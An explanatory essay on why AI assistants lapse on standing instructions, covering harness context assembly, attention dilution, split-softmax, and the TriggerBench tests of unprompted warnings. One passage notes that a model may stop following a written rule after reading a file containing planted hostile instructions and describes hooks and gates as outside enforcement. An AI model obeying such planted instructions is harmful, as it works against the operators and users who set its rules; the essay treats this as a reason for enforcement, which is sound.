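# Why AI assistants fail to act on standing instructions, and how external triggers compensate

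## Standing instructions and the points at which they can fail

A standing instruction is one that a person gives an AI assistant once and expects it to follow whenever it applies. Examples include "answer in British spelling", "delete nothing until I approve" and "run the tests after every edit". People give such instructions in conversation, companies write them into their products, and programmers keep them in files that a coding assistant loads when it starts work. Assistants follow them most of the time. When an assistant fails to follow one, it often still has the instruction in its context and can repeat it correctly if asked.

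Software makers have responded by moving part of the job out of the model and into a small program that watches for an event, such as a change to a file, and then inserts a reminder, runs a command or refuses an action. How an instruction reaches the model determines which lapses such a program can fix.

### How an instruction reaches the model

An assistant produces text with a large language model, which takes in one long text, the context, and writes a continuation. Engineers measure the context's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ordinary software called the harness assembles the context, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in enough detail to follow a single request through it.

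The context opens with a system message, a list of the tools available to the model (such as a shell for running commands), and a set of instructions written for that particular model. An operator's instructions at the start of the context are called the system prompt. The Codex harness then adds a description of the agent's permissions, any further instructions from the developer's settings, the user's own standing instructions, and a note of the current folder. It collects the user's instructions from several places and puts the more specific ones later. The request the user has just typed comes after all of this.

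The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls first.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, similarly keep standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md; other agents use AGENTS.md. Anthropic says in its documentation that the harness delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance".

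Each of these calls to the model is separate. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that by default developers must send the full conversation history with every request, and OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a stored chain of responses as input to each new one. Providers can also make a call cheaper by reusing the computation for an unchanged opening stretch of context, but under either arrangement the model still does nothing between calls.

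An ordinary program would implement "run the tests after every edit" as an event listener, which is code that runs whenever a file changes. A model has only the text of the instruction in its context, and nothing in the model waits for an edit. After each edit, the harness sends the context back with a line at the end reporting the change. The model follows the instruction only if, while producing its next output, it connects that line with the instruction many pages earlier, and it has to do this again after every edit.

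So one instruction is really a long series of separate chances to comply, and the useful measure is the compliance rate: the share of occasions calling for the instruction on which the assistant followed it. Suppose a session contains forty edits and the agent runs the tests after 95% of edits on average. It will miss two in a typical session. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of a session with no miss at all is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13%. (They probably aren't independent. An instruction that has dropped out of the context stays out for every later edit.)

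### Four ways to miss an occasion

Suppose the agent changes a file and, without running any tests, tells the user that the bug is fixed. At least four explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies.

An instruction may be missing from the context because the harness never loaded it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only once the agent works with another file there, and by default it ignores AGENTS.md if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. If an instruction file that loads on demand exceeds a size limit (40,000 characters for a model with a 200,000-token context), the model gets only the beginning and a note to read the rest. An instruction can also be lost partway through a conversation. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, so when a conversation nears the limit, the harness performs compaction,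 which replaces the conversation with a shorter summary. If the user typed "run the tests after every edit" into the chat and the summary covers only the bug being fixed, the model no longer has that instruction.

Skills are a special case of instructions being absent from the context. A skill is a stored procedure. At first, the context contains only its name and description, and the full text is added when the user calls for the skill or the model selects it. If a team puts its testing routine in a skill, the routine stays mostly out of the context until someone or the model recognizes that it applies.

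An instruction may be present but have little influence, for example because it is on line 340 of a long file or because it is vague. An agent can satisfy "test your changes" in many ways. Anthropic advises users to write "Run npm test before committing" instead (npm is a common tool for JavaScript projects), and to keep each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. It also warns that when two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Its documentation includes no measurements to support these recommendations. Text loses influence for reasons related to attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens while producing the next one.

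The model can also fail to recognise that an instruction applies. If the rule is about edits, the agent may have renamed something across twelve files with a shell command, so the latest text in its context looks like command output rather than an edit. Or it might have changed a configuration file without treating that as the kind of edit the rule covers. The model would have followed the instruction if something had linked it to the event.

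Finally, the model may recognise that the instruction applies but put another demand first. For example, the user may have asked for an immediate one-line answer, the test suite may take eleven minutes, or the request may have come with two other jobs. Sometimes the model's written reasoning shows this, because it mentions the tests and then moves on without running them.

These lapses look identical from the outside because no tests ran in any of them. A missing instruction is the easiest cause to check, because Claude Code has a command that lists the instruction files it loaded at launch. If the agent can correctly state the rule about tests when asked, the instruction is present, but this doesn't show that the agent would think of it after an edit, because the question supplies the cue that was missing then.

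Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test for this gap in *TriggerBench*. In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things for many turns, and then says "I've arrived". They score whether the model brings up the cello unprompted, then repeat the same dialogue with a question about where the cello is and score the answer. A model that stays silent in the first case but answers correctly in the second has not lost the information. To isolate the effect of competing demands, they add an unrelated request to the message that should prompt the reminder without changing the message's original wording, so that any extra failures come from the added request. Their scenarios are harder than most standing instructions in one respect, because the user never asks for a reminder and the model has to work out for itself that one is due.

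Weak influence and an unrecognised occasion are the hardest failures to tell apart. If an agent skips the tests after an edit but runs them after the same edit once the instruction file is cut in half, the problem seems to be weak influence. But a model that gave the rule more weight might also have linked it to more events. The four failures are grouped by what would fix them and need not correspond to four separate processes inside the model.

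### Prospective and retrospective memory

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for decades. They distinguish retrospective memory, which is recalling a fact or an instruction when prompted, from prospective memory, which is remembering to perform an intended action at the right time without a further prompt. *Prospective Memory*, a handbook chapter by Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, gives the example of having to buy bread on the way home from work. The task has a retrospective part, remembering what to do and when, and a prospective part, remembering that there is something to do. Someone who forgets to stop at the bakery may still be able to say that evening what she had meant to buy.

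Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, studied prospective memory in the laboratory. They asked young and old adults to perform an action whenever a target event occurred, and also gave them three tests of retrospective memory. The older adults did worse than the young adults on the retrospective tests but not on the prospective one, and the analysis found no reliable relation between the two kinds of score. The experiments also found that external aids improved prospective memory. In later versions of the method, participants typically decide whether strings of letters are real words and must also remember, without a reminder, to press a special key when a particular target appears. Later studies, which Bayen and colleagues review, treat prospective and retrospective memory as related but distinct.

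Intentions can be tied to an event or to a time. In *Aging and Prospective Memory*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues asked participants in one experiment to act every ten minutes and in another to act whenever a certain word appeared. They presumed that the time-based task depended more on participants prompting themselves to remember. According to the review of earlier work in *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory*, people are typically less accurate on time-based tasks, but that study found the opposite using a computerised set of household chores.

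"Run the tests after every edit" is an event-based instruction, and each edit at least appears in the model's context. "Check the build every ten minutes" is time-based, which is harder for a model to follow than for a person who can see a clock. The model does not run at the ten-minute mark unless the harness calls it, and it can tell how much time has passed only from text that the harness supplies.

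The failures of assistants correspond fairly well to the stages psychologists distinguish in carrying out an intention. Bayen and colleagues describe a model in which a person forms an intention, retains it, initiates the action and carries it out. A later refinement splits initiation into detecting the cue, retrieving the intention and coordinating it with whatever else the person is doing. An instruction that has dropped out of the context resembles a failure of retention, an unnoticed edit resembles a failure to detect the cue, and a test run skipped because of a request for a quick answer resembles a failure of coordination. Weak influence fits less well but is closest to a failure of retrieval.

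The comparison with human forgetting is an analogy between behaviours. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026), an experimental study of models that drop formatting rules while solving problems, uses the careful phrase "functional analog". People keep an intention in long-term memory while they do something else, and according to one prominent theory they must also use some attention to watch for the cue. A language model either has the instruction in its context word for word or doesn't, and it doesn't watch for the cue between calls. Zhang and colleagues use "attention hijacking" to describe a drop in models' scores when another request arrives with the cue. The drop is real, but it does not show that a model forgets in the way a person does.

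### Which external trigger suits which failure

An external trigger is a rule that software outside the model runs when a defined event occurs. A hook is a trigger attached to a fixed point in the harness's working loop, such as the moment before a tool call. A reminder is text added to the context during a session to restate an instruction or point to it. A gate is a trigger that can block an action regardless of the model's output. The terms overlap because "hook" refers to where a trigger is attached, while "reminder" and "gate" refer to what it does, so one hook can both deliver reminders and act as a gate.

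When an instruction is missing from the context, the remedy is to put its text back. Claude Code's harness does this by rereading the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder from disk after each compaction. Users can also tie a rule to certain files, so that the harness loads it when the agent opens one of them. The trigger has to include the instruction itself, because a reminder to "follow the testing rule" doesn't help if the rule is no longer in the context.

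When an instruction is in the context but has little influence, the obvious thing to try is a short reminder near the end. On recent Claude models, Anthropic lets developers add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start. Codex appends a new message when the user changes its permissions, although Bolin says this is for efficiency, because leaving the earlier text unchanged lets the provider reuse its computation. Whether a late reminder has more influence would have to be tested.

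When a model doesn't recognise that an instruction applies, the remedy is a hook on the relevant event. Software detects a file edit, for example, so the model doesn't have to. The hook can then insert "you have changed a file, now run the tests". But a hook fires only on events that its definition covers. If it monitors only the agent's editing tool, it will miss files changed by a shell command.

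When a standing instruction competes with the user's request, a reminder works poorly because it only adds more text for the model to weigh against that request, and the model may favor the request again. A gate works better, and could block the agent from committing its changes (recording them in the project's history) until the tests have passed. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends this kind of enforcement for anything that must never happen, because a model can fail to follow a written rule under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file containing planted hostile instructions. For rules of the form "every time X, always do Y", the article recommends a hook that performs the action itself.

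A hook that runs the tests after each edit works whichever of these failures would otherwise have occurred, because the model doesn't have to read, recall or choose anything. This is possible only because software can detect an edit and run the tests as a command. The instruction "Ask me before you change anything customers will notice" doesn't give software an event to detect or a command to run, because a program would first have to judge what customers will notice. Claude Code hooks can pass such a judgement to a language model, but the model can get it wrong.

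## Theory: why early text loses influence as a conversation grows

An instruction at the start of the context can lose influence because attention mixes it with everything that comes after it. Simple arithmetic predicts that its influence will weaken as the context grows.

### Attention as a weighted average

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a score for each token so far by comparing that token's vector with the newest token's vector. It then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The head's output is an average of vectors derived from those tokens, using these weights.

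Attention weights always add up to 1, so any weight a new token receives comes out of the weight of the others, an effect called dilution. If all tokens scored equally, instructions that took up m of the n tokens in a context would receive m/n of the weight. In this simplified case, which doesn't describe any particular model, 500 tokens of instructions would receive 25% of the weight in a 2,000-token context but only 0.5% in a 100,000-token one.

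Trained models don't score all tokens equally, of course. If each instruction token scores higher than every other token by an amount d, the instructions' share is

m·e^d / (m·e^d + n − m).

To hold 25% at 100,000 tokens, the 500 instruction tokens need a d of about 4.2, which makes each of them count for as much as 66 ordinary tokens. At a million tokens, they need a d of about 6.5.

| Score advantage d | 2,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
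|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 71% | 28% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 4.2 | 96% | 78% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 98% | 85% | 35% |

The score advantage matters as much as the length, and it varies with the token that the head is comparing the instruction with. A user's question about the testing rule might give that rule a large advantage, while a line reporting a changed file might give it almost none. The same rule in the same context could then get 85% of a head's attention in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

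The formula also assumes that no other text competes for the head's attention, but a long coding session probably contains plenty of other text about tests. If 5,000 of the other tokens also had an advantage of 4.2, the instructions' share at 100,000 tokens would be 7% instead of 25%.

### Drift within eight rounds of dialogue

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how quickly chatbots stray from a system prompt. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to always reply in French and one to respond with joy. After eight rounds, they went back and replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question, then had a short program score the new answer. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

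Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts of this kind and averaged the scores over 200 conversations. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds and began to follow its partner's. They ruled out the partner's prompt as the cause by repeating the test with that prompt left empty. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 kept to its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

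Both models are long out of date, but drift has not disappeared. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. The same four models judged the symptoms visible in the dialogue, which kept declining until the last turn when nothing restated the role. This decline can't be converted into a compliance rate for an instruction like "run the tests after every edit", because a role has no clear occasions on which a model either complies or doesn't.

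To look for a cause, Li and colleagues followed one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations and added up the weight it gave to the system prompt. The total dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level while the model was writing a single reply. They point out that dilution alone doesn't explain this pattern. Tokens from the model and the user lengthen the context equally, so dilution should make the total fall steadily throughout.

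The researchers' own explanation is geometric. In a simplified model, they prove that the vectors of tokens the model generates stay within roughly the same narrow cone of directions as those of the system prompt. Tokens from someone else can point in other directions and widen the cone. On this account, the system prompt loses influence almost entirely because of text the model didn't write. They also found that a version of LLaMA2-7B trained on human feedback gave the system prompt more weight, but that weight still declined. They note that they observed drift and falling attention together, which doesn't establish that one causes the other.

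### Split-softmax

If falling attention causes the drift, raising attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with split-softmax, a method that changes every attention operation while the model runs and needs no retraining.

The method adds up the weights on the system prompt's tokens to get their share, π, and replaces it with π^k, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses in advance. Because π is less than 1, this raises the share unless k is 1. The method then multiplies each weight on the system prompt by π^k/π and every other weight by (1 − π^k)/(1 − π). The weights still add up to 1, and the proportions within each group stay the same.

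With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Each system prompt token gets five times its former weight, and every other token loses a sixth of its weight. The method doesn't guarantee any minimum share, since a share of 0.01% would become only 1%.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other remedies on the 70B model, using only five system prompts. One repeated the system prompt before the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Strengthening any of the three lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at equal losses on that test. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the alternatives. It worked better early in the conversation, while repetition worked better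 later.

Repetition might hold up in long conversations because it prevents dilution. A 500-token prompt repeated every 2,000 tokens keeps its 25% share however long the conversation gets, although by 100,000 tokens the copies take up 25,000 of them. Repetition is also available to anyone who controls the text sent to a model, whereas split-softmax needs access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service don't have.

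### The "no-hair" theorem

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, turns the dilution argument into a mathematical proof. (A transformer is the type of network behind current language models. The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it.)

Xiang follows two different prompts with the same text, so any difference between the model's internal vectors later in that text must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset and asks how fast it shrinks as the text continues.

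The proof requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits, which follows from how these models rescale their vectors before each layer. It also requires that those vectors not shrink close to zero before rescaling. Xiang checked this second condition on sample texts but did not prove it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover models that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, or models designed to increase their attention scores as the context grows.

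If scores are limited, no token can receive more than a fixed multiple of an equal share. The direct attention to a prompt of P tokens therefore has a ceiling that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. The prompt can also act indirectly. Later tokens pick up traces of it and pass them on to the tokens that follow, a process Xiang calls relay. Relay can begin only in the second layer, because after the first layer no later token has passed anything on yet. Each further layer slows the decline by at most one factor of the logarithm of t. For a model with L layers, the offset is therefore at most

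C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t,

where C is a constant that depends on the model. Logarithms grow so slowly that the 1/t eventually wins and the offset goes to zero.

However, in Pythia-160m, a small open model, the bound becomes informative only when the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. Xiang acknowledges that it is not useful for a session of 100,000 tokens.

The measurements are more relevant to texts of ordinary length. Xiang tested Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond the first few layers of the trained models, the offset fell roughly as t to the power of −0.55 to −0.7. With an exponent of −0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the offset, whereas a 1/t law would leave a tenth. Untrained networks of the same design lost the prompt more slowly, because relay preserved more of it.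 In the smallest Pythia model, the effects of two unrelated sentences converged at about the same rate as those of two sentences that differed by a single word.

### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang then tried to stop the decline by cancelling the dilution. The intervention raises the prompt tokens' scores by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the ratio of context length to prompt length. For a 500-token prompt in a 100,000-token context, that amount would be about 5.3.

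In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, boosting the prompt reduced the exponent of decline from 0.65 to 0.25. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, and the exponent fell only to 0.53. Some effect was to be expected, because those tokens already carry traces of the prompt. Both boosts made the model worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 16% with the prompt boost and by 10% with the placebo.

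Xiang concludes that the forgetting seen in these networks requires dilution. The experiment doesn't quite establish this for trained models, because an attention boost that grows with length could offset a loss of influence from any cause. The result shows that extra attention can preserve a prompt's influence, but it doesn't identify what had reduced it. The evidence is stronger for untrained networks, where the same boost, calculated from length alone, removed nearly all the decline.

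The boost also changed behaviour. Xiang told a small Qwen2.5 chat model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A boost at half strength raised the share of samples entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a larger Qwen2.5 model, a constant boost did as well as one that grew with length, which suggests that the benefit comes from extra attention to the instruction, however that attention varies. The boost had a drawback here too, as the share of the larger model's outputs whose second half included discussion of the instruction itself rose from 19% to at least 56%.

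### Why attention weights can mislead

Xiang found that attention weights are a poor guide to influence. Early in training, they don't reflect information that reaches a token through relay. In fully trained models, much of the weight goes to "attention sinks", such as the first token of the context, which attract weight regardless of their content and pass on nothing specific to the prompt. A system prompt can therefore receive a lot of attention that has nothing to do with its instructions.

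This weakens the attention evidence from Li and colleagues, who added up raw weights in a single head. It doesn't affect their finding that chatbots drift, because they got that by scoring the replies.

The two papers also disagree about whether the model's own text weakens the system prompt's influence. Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt held steady while the model was writing. In a preliminary test on a few handwritten prompts, Xiang found that the offset shrank at about the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text. They measured different quantities in different models, so neither result refutes the other. The question matters for coding agents, whose contexts consist largely of their own output and the results of their tool calls. If the model's own text doesn't have this effect, long stretches of reasoning shouldn't weaken a rule, but long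 tool results might.

### Instructions that a model can recite but does not follow

*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) tested whether models fail to follow earlier instructions because they can no longer repeat them. Han assembled about 1,100 conversations in which a model must use earlier instructions to answer later requests correctly. In one task, the user asks the model to keep certain details secret and later asks for an email reply in which they might naturally appear. In another, the user asks the model to give a warning whenever some condition is met.

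OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lower on five of the nine tasks as the conversation got longer. Its scores fell less on tasks that mainly required finding earlier information. When asked to repeat a particular earlier instruction, it got a perfect score in 61% of cases and averaged 0.82 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the wording matches the correct answer. Han concludes that the model had the instructions available but failed to keep track of them and follow them.

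The evidence for this is a little indirect. Han tested recall in a separate task built from a subset of the conversations, so the results show good average recall and declining performance, but not both for the same instruction. The paired questions in TriggerBench make that comparison directly. Han also suggests that the models pay too little attention to earlier instructions, and supports this with two attention maps of failures by a different model, Llama-3.2. Such maps show the kind of raw weights that Xiang warns about.

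A model can still recall an early instruction after dilution has weakened its influence, because a request to repeat the third instruction raises that instruction's attention score. A request for an email doesn't raise the score of an earlier request for secrecy unless the model connects the two.

Leins and colleagues make a distinction like Han's when they suggest that drift may partly be a failure to enact a role in a particular context, not only a failure to retain it. They also cite *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2026), which by their account argues that transformer attention cannot strengthen its focus on a task as interference from other text increases.

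According to the formula, an instruction keeps a constant share of attention only if its score advantage grows with the logarithm of the context's length. Standard attention doesn't supply that growth automatically. The weakness may still be avoidable, since Xiang's boost supplied the growth from outside, and training on human feedback raised the weight that LLaMA2-7B gave to its system prompt. The recall results suggest that a relevant cue can also raise the score of a particular instruction.

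### Why one rule holds and another fails

Dilution plausibly explains why instructions weaken gradually, on average, as a conversation gets longer. Experiments on coding agents test whether this happens within a working session. Dilution doesn't explain why, after 100,000 tokens, an agent might still follow a rule to use British spelling but no longer follow a rule to run the tests. Both rules are in the same context and compete with the same amount of text. If all tokens scored equally, each token of either rule would have the same weight. The difference must come from the scores or from something other than attention, and the theory doesn't predict the score of any particular rule.

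Some failures also come too early for dilution to be a good explanation. In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to begin every reply with the letter "o" and keep replies under 200 words. The chatbot begins its first answer correctly but drops the "o" in the second, when the context is still very short. Hong and colleagues attribute such failures to dilution, earlier errors that spread through the conversation, and a shift of focus towards the current topic. They also wrongly claim that standard attention gives all tokens equal weight, when in fact the scores set the weights.

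Rules may differ in this way because following some of them leaves examples in the text. Xiang let models write freely from different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from the recent output alone. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language in more than 80% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. Text already written in French makes more French likely, even if the original prompt has little direct influence.

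British spelling may persist for the same reason, since every page the agent writes adds more examples of it. The instruction "Run the tests after every edit" produces examples only when the agent follows it. If the agent skips the tests a few times, the context contains several examples of edits without tests, which could make another omission more likely. This extrapolates from Xiang's experiment, which did not include rules that apply only on certain occasions.

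Dilution alone also gives little reason to expect a short reminder to work. If all tokens scored equally, a 20-token reminder at the end of a 100,000-token context would receive 0.02% of the attention, the same as at the beginning. A reminder can do better only if its tokens score higher than the rest, because they are recent or because they match what the model is doing at that moment. Recency may well help, since Xiang found that the first layer of Pythia-160m came to favour recent text during training.

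## Controlled tests of acting on an instruction when its moment comes

Researchers can study why a model follows one rule and misses another by changing one part of a conversation, such as the wording of the rule or the event that calls for it, and keeping the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues did this in TriggerBench, a set of 1,265 tasks published in June 2026.

### How TriggerBench works

Like the cello example, each scenario has an early remark, several unrelated exchanges and a later message that should prompt a particular warning. Zhang and colleagues call the later message the trigger, but it is a cue in the conversation, not an external trigger.

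| Category | Early remark | Later message |
|---|---|---|
| State-tracking | The user will share their screen in a client meeting | The user is about to open their bank's website |
| Time | Cell samples must go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes | After 38 minutes, the user is leaving for lunch |
| Rules | The user must not place a takeout order over $50 | The user asks for an $85 sushi platter |
| Interrupted tasks | The user stops writing a performance review to help a cousin with a maths problem | The cousin now understands the problem |
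| Coding | A developer has switched off a permission check while debugging | The developer asks to release the software |

The researchers wrote 82 scenarios by hand, used a language model to generate more, and kept 488 after checking them. They kept a scenario only if GPT-4.1 gave the right warning when it saw just the remark and the cue, and failed in five attempts when it saw just the cue. The second condition was meant to prevent models from succeeding through common sense alone.

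Each scenario has a plain version and an overloaded version, in which an unrelated request arrives with the cue. Another 289 tasks are negative versions, in which the danger has passed or never arose and the model should stay silent. Every scenario except the coding ones also has a matched recall question, 440 in total. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained the warning. In a sample of 104 responses, its verdicts agreed with one researcher's on 94% and another's on 93%.

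Outside the coding scenarios, the system prompt included an instruction to watch for forgotten objects, approaching commitments, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, and to mention them when the situation called for it. The coding prompt had a more general instruction to give warnings. A model that doesn't mention a cello in the trunk has therefore also failed to follow a standing instruction from the operator.

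### Recall and unprompted warnings

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It answered at least 98% of recall questions correctly at every length, but its rate of unprompted warnings on the same conversations fell from over 90% to under 40%.

The recall scores show that missing text did not cause the failures. They don't show whether the remark had too little influence or the model didn't recognise the occasion, because a question like "Where did you put the laptop charger?" helps with both problems.

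The starting figure of over 90% comes from conversations that contained only the remark and the cue. In the main test, where conversations averaged about 2,500 tokens, GPT-4o gave the warning in 63% of plain cases. That test includes the coding scenarios, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the decline seems to occur while the context is still short.

GPT-4o did better when it wrote its own reply to the early remark than when the researchers supplied one. They compare this to the generation effect in psychology, in which people remember material better when they produced it themselves. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, also declined. A reasoning version of Qwen3, an open model, fell from 96% to 44% over the same range of lengths.

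Li and colleagues and Xiang disagreed on whether a model's own text can weaken an earlier instruction, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on this. They placed a competition maths problem between the remark and the cue, and kept all of Qwen3's written reasoning in the context. The model gave the warning in about 76% of cases after the problems with the shortest reasoning (around 3,000 tokens), but in only about 40% after those with the longest (around 50,000). Most of the added text was the model's own, which suggests that long stretches of reasoning can weaken an earlier instruction. But harder problems also produced longer reasoning, so the decline may not be due to length alone.

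Difficulty seemed to matter separately from length. When its reasoning ran from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the warning in 47% of cases where it had solved the problem and 38% where it hadn't. The researchers interpret this as a measure of spare reasoning capacity. The difference in warning rates could also reflect differences in the text, since a failed solution may contain more false starts that compete for attention.

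### Asking for a reminder

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the scenarios more like ordinary standing instructions by adding an explicit request to the early remark, such as asking for a heads-up if the user seemed to have forgotten. The request didn't reveal what the later cue would be, and the rest of the conversation stayed the same.

For GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, this raised the rate of correct warnings on the plain state-tracking scenarios from 57.4% to 100%. The model could therefore connect the cue with the remark in all 108 scenarios, but without a request it often didn't make the connection or didn't act on it.

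An explicit request still helped in longer conversations, but compliance fell below 100%. At 40,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 gave the warning in 80.6% of plain cases with the request and 31.5% without it. When an unrelated task arrived with the cue, the rates were 40.7% and 13.0%. Rates were lower still in the interrupted-task scenarios, at 23.2% and zero under the same conditions.

The explicit request also reduced how often GPT-4.1 stayed silent in short state-tracking conversations where no warning was due, from 82.4% to 73.2%.

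### Shared words between a rule and its occasion

In one version of the cello scenario, the user says that the cello is in the trunk of the taxi because it wouldn't fit on the back seat with the luggage. Much later, the user writes, "We just pulled up to my building. Finally home." The two messages share no content words. To give the warning, the model has to infer that the ride is over and that the taxi will leave with the cello.

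The takeout scenario is easier in this respect. The rule and the later request share the words "place", "order" and "dollars", so the request itself serves as a reminder of the rule.

Zhang and colleagues counted shared words after removing very common words and those with fewer than four letters. In the state-tracking, time and interrupted-task categories, at least 94% of pairs shared none, compared with only 5% in the rules category. GPT-4o still gave the warning in about 90% of the rules scenarios at 100,000 tokens, while its rates in the other three categories fell sharply. (The length experiment didn't include coding.)

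The researchers argue that the model finds the rule more easily when the latest message shares words with it. A matching word could give the rule the score advantage that the attention formula requires in a long context.

But they did not vary the number of shared words within the same type of scenario. The rules scenarios also differ in that the early remark is usually phrased as a rule and the later message often breaks it outright. Shared words aren't necessary in short conversations. GPT-4.1 gave the warning in 96.4% of plain interrupted-task cases in the main test, although almost none of those pairs shared a word. At 40,000 tokens, its rate in those cases was 73.2%, compared with 90.2% for the rules scenarios.

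If shared words do help, developers could write rules using the words that will appear when the rule applies. For example, "Run the tests before git commit" shares two words with the command that records the changes, while "Run the tests after every edit" may share none with a line reporting that the agent has changed a file called parser.py. TriggerBench didn't test such rewording. A model faces a similar matching problem when it chooses a skill from its description.

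### Why similarity search misses the rule

Some assistants store old messages outside the context and retrieve only those that resemble the latest one. Software converts each message into a vector, called an embedding, and ranks the stored messages by the angle between their embeddings and the new message's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

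In the state-tracking scenarios, the early remark had an average similarity of 0.480 to the later cue and 0.475 to the unrelated messages. The search therefore had little basis for choosing the cello over the other things the user had talked about on the way home.

Zhang and colleagues tested a search that retrieved the six most similar earlier messages.

| Category | Pairs sharing no content word | Remark retrieved, plain version | Remark retrieved, overloaded version |
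|---|---|---|---|
| State-tracking | 94% | 72.2% | 24.1% |
| Time | 98% | 56.6% | 15.4% |
| Rules | 5% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Interrupted tasks | 96% | 100% | 91.1% |
| Coding | 58% | 100% | 100% |

(Some rules scenarios depend on two early remarks, and the table gives the rate for the first.)

The conversations were short, which inflates some of these rates. A typical coding scenario had about eight earlier messages, so six chosen at random would usually include the right one. For state-tracking, six random messages would include the remark about 38% of the time. The search did better than that with a plain cue but worse when an unrelated request arrived too, probably because the request pulled the search towards other messages.

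In one of the time scenarios, the user says they and their partner always drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 pm. Later, after an afternoon of organising camera files, the user asks what time it is. The search returned six messages about photography. The model answered that it was 4:35 and didn't mention the toast.

Another memory system, a simplified version of Letta, succeeded because it had copied the toast into a short list of important facts that was always in the context. It had the relevant remark available in 95.1% of the plain time scenarios. Its advantage came from selecting important facts when the user mentioned them, before the later cue was known.

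TriggerBench is designed to make this kind of search difficult, so it may exaggerate how often the problem arises. For *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) had a language model write 48 similar scenarios without checking their similarity scores. Only 17% of the first batch and 29% of the second were hard, meaning that the early remark ranked in the bottom half of the conversation by similarity to the cue.

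The search placed the remark among its top five results in none of the 22 hard tasks and in 55% of the other 74, or about 43% of all cases. Groff's set is small and synthetic, but it suggests that similarity search often misses a relevant remark even when nobody has designed the wording to defeat it.

### False alarms

A model could pass every positive test by repeating every earlier remark at every opportunity. The negative versions guard against this. In the negative version of the cello scenario, the user mentions that the driver has already reminded them about the instrument, so the model should say nothing when the taxi arrives.

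| Model | Warned, plain version | Warned, overloaded version | Correctly stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.94% |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was the best at giving warnings, but at high effort it stayed silent in only 43.94% of the cases where it should have. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. The silence scores cover only state-tracking, rules and coding, because the researchers couldn't write natural negative versions for the other two categories.

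The system prompt probably contributed to the false alarms. It told models that a warning was better than letting the user forget, although it also told them not to repeat a reminder they had already given.

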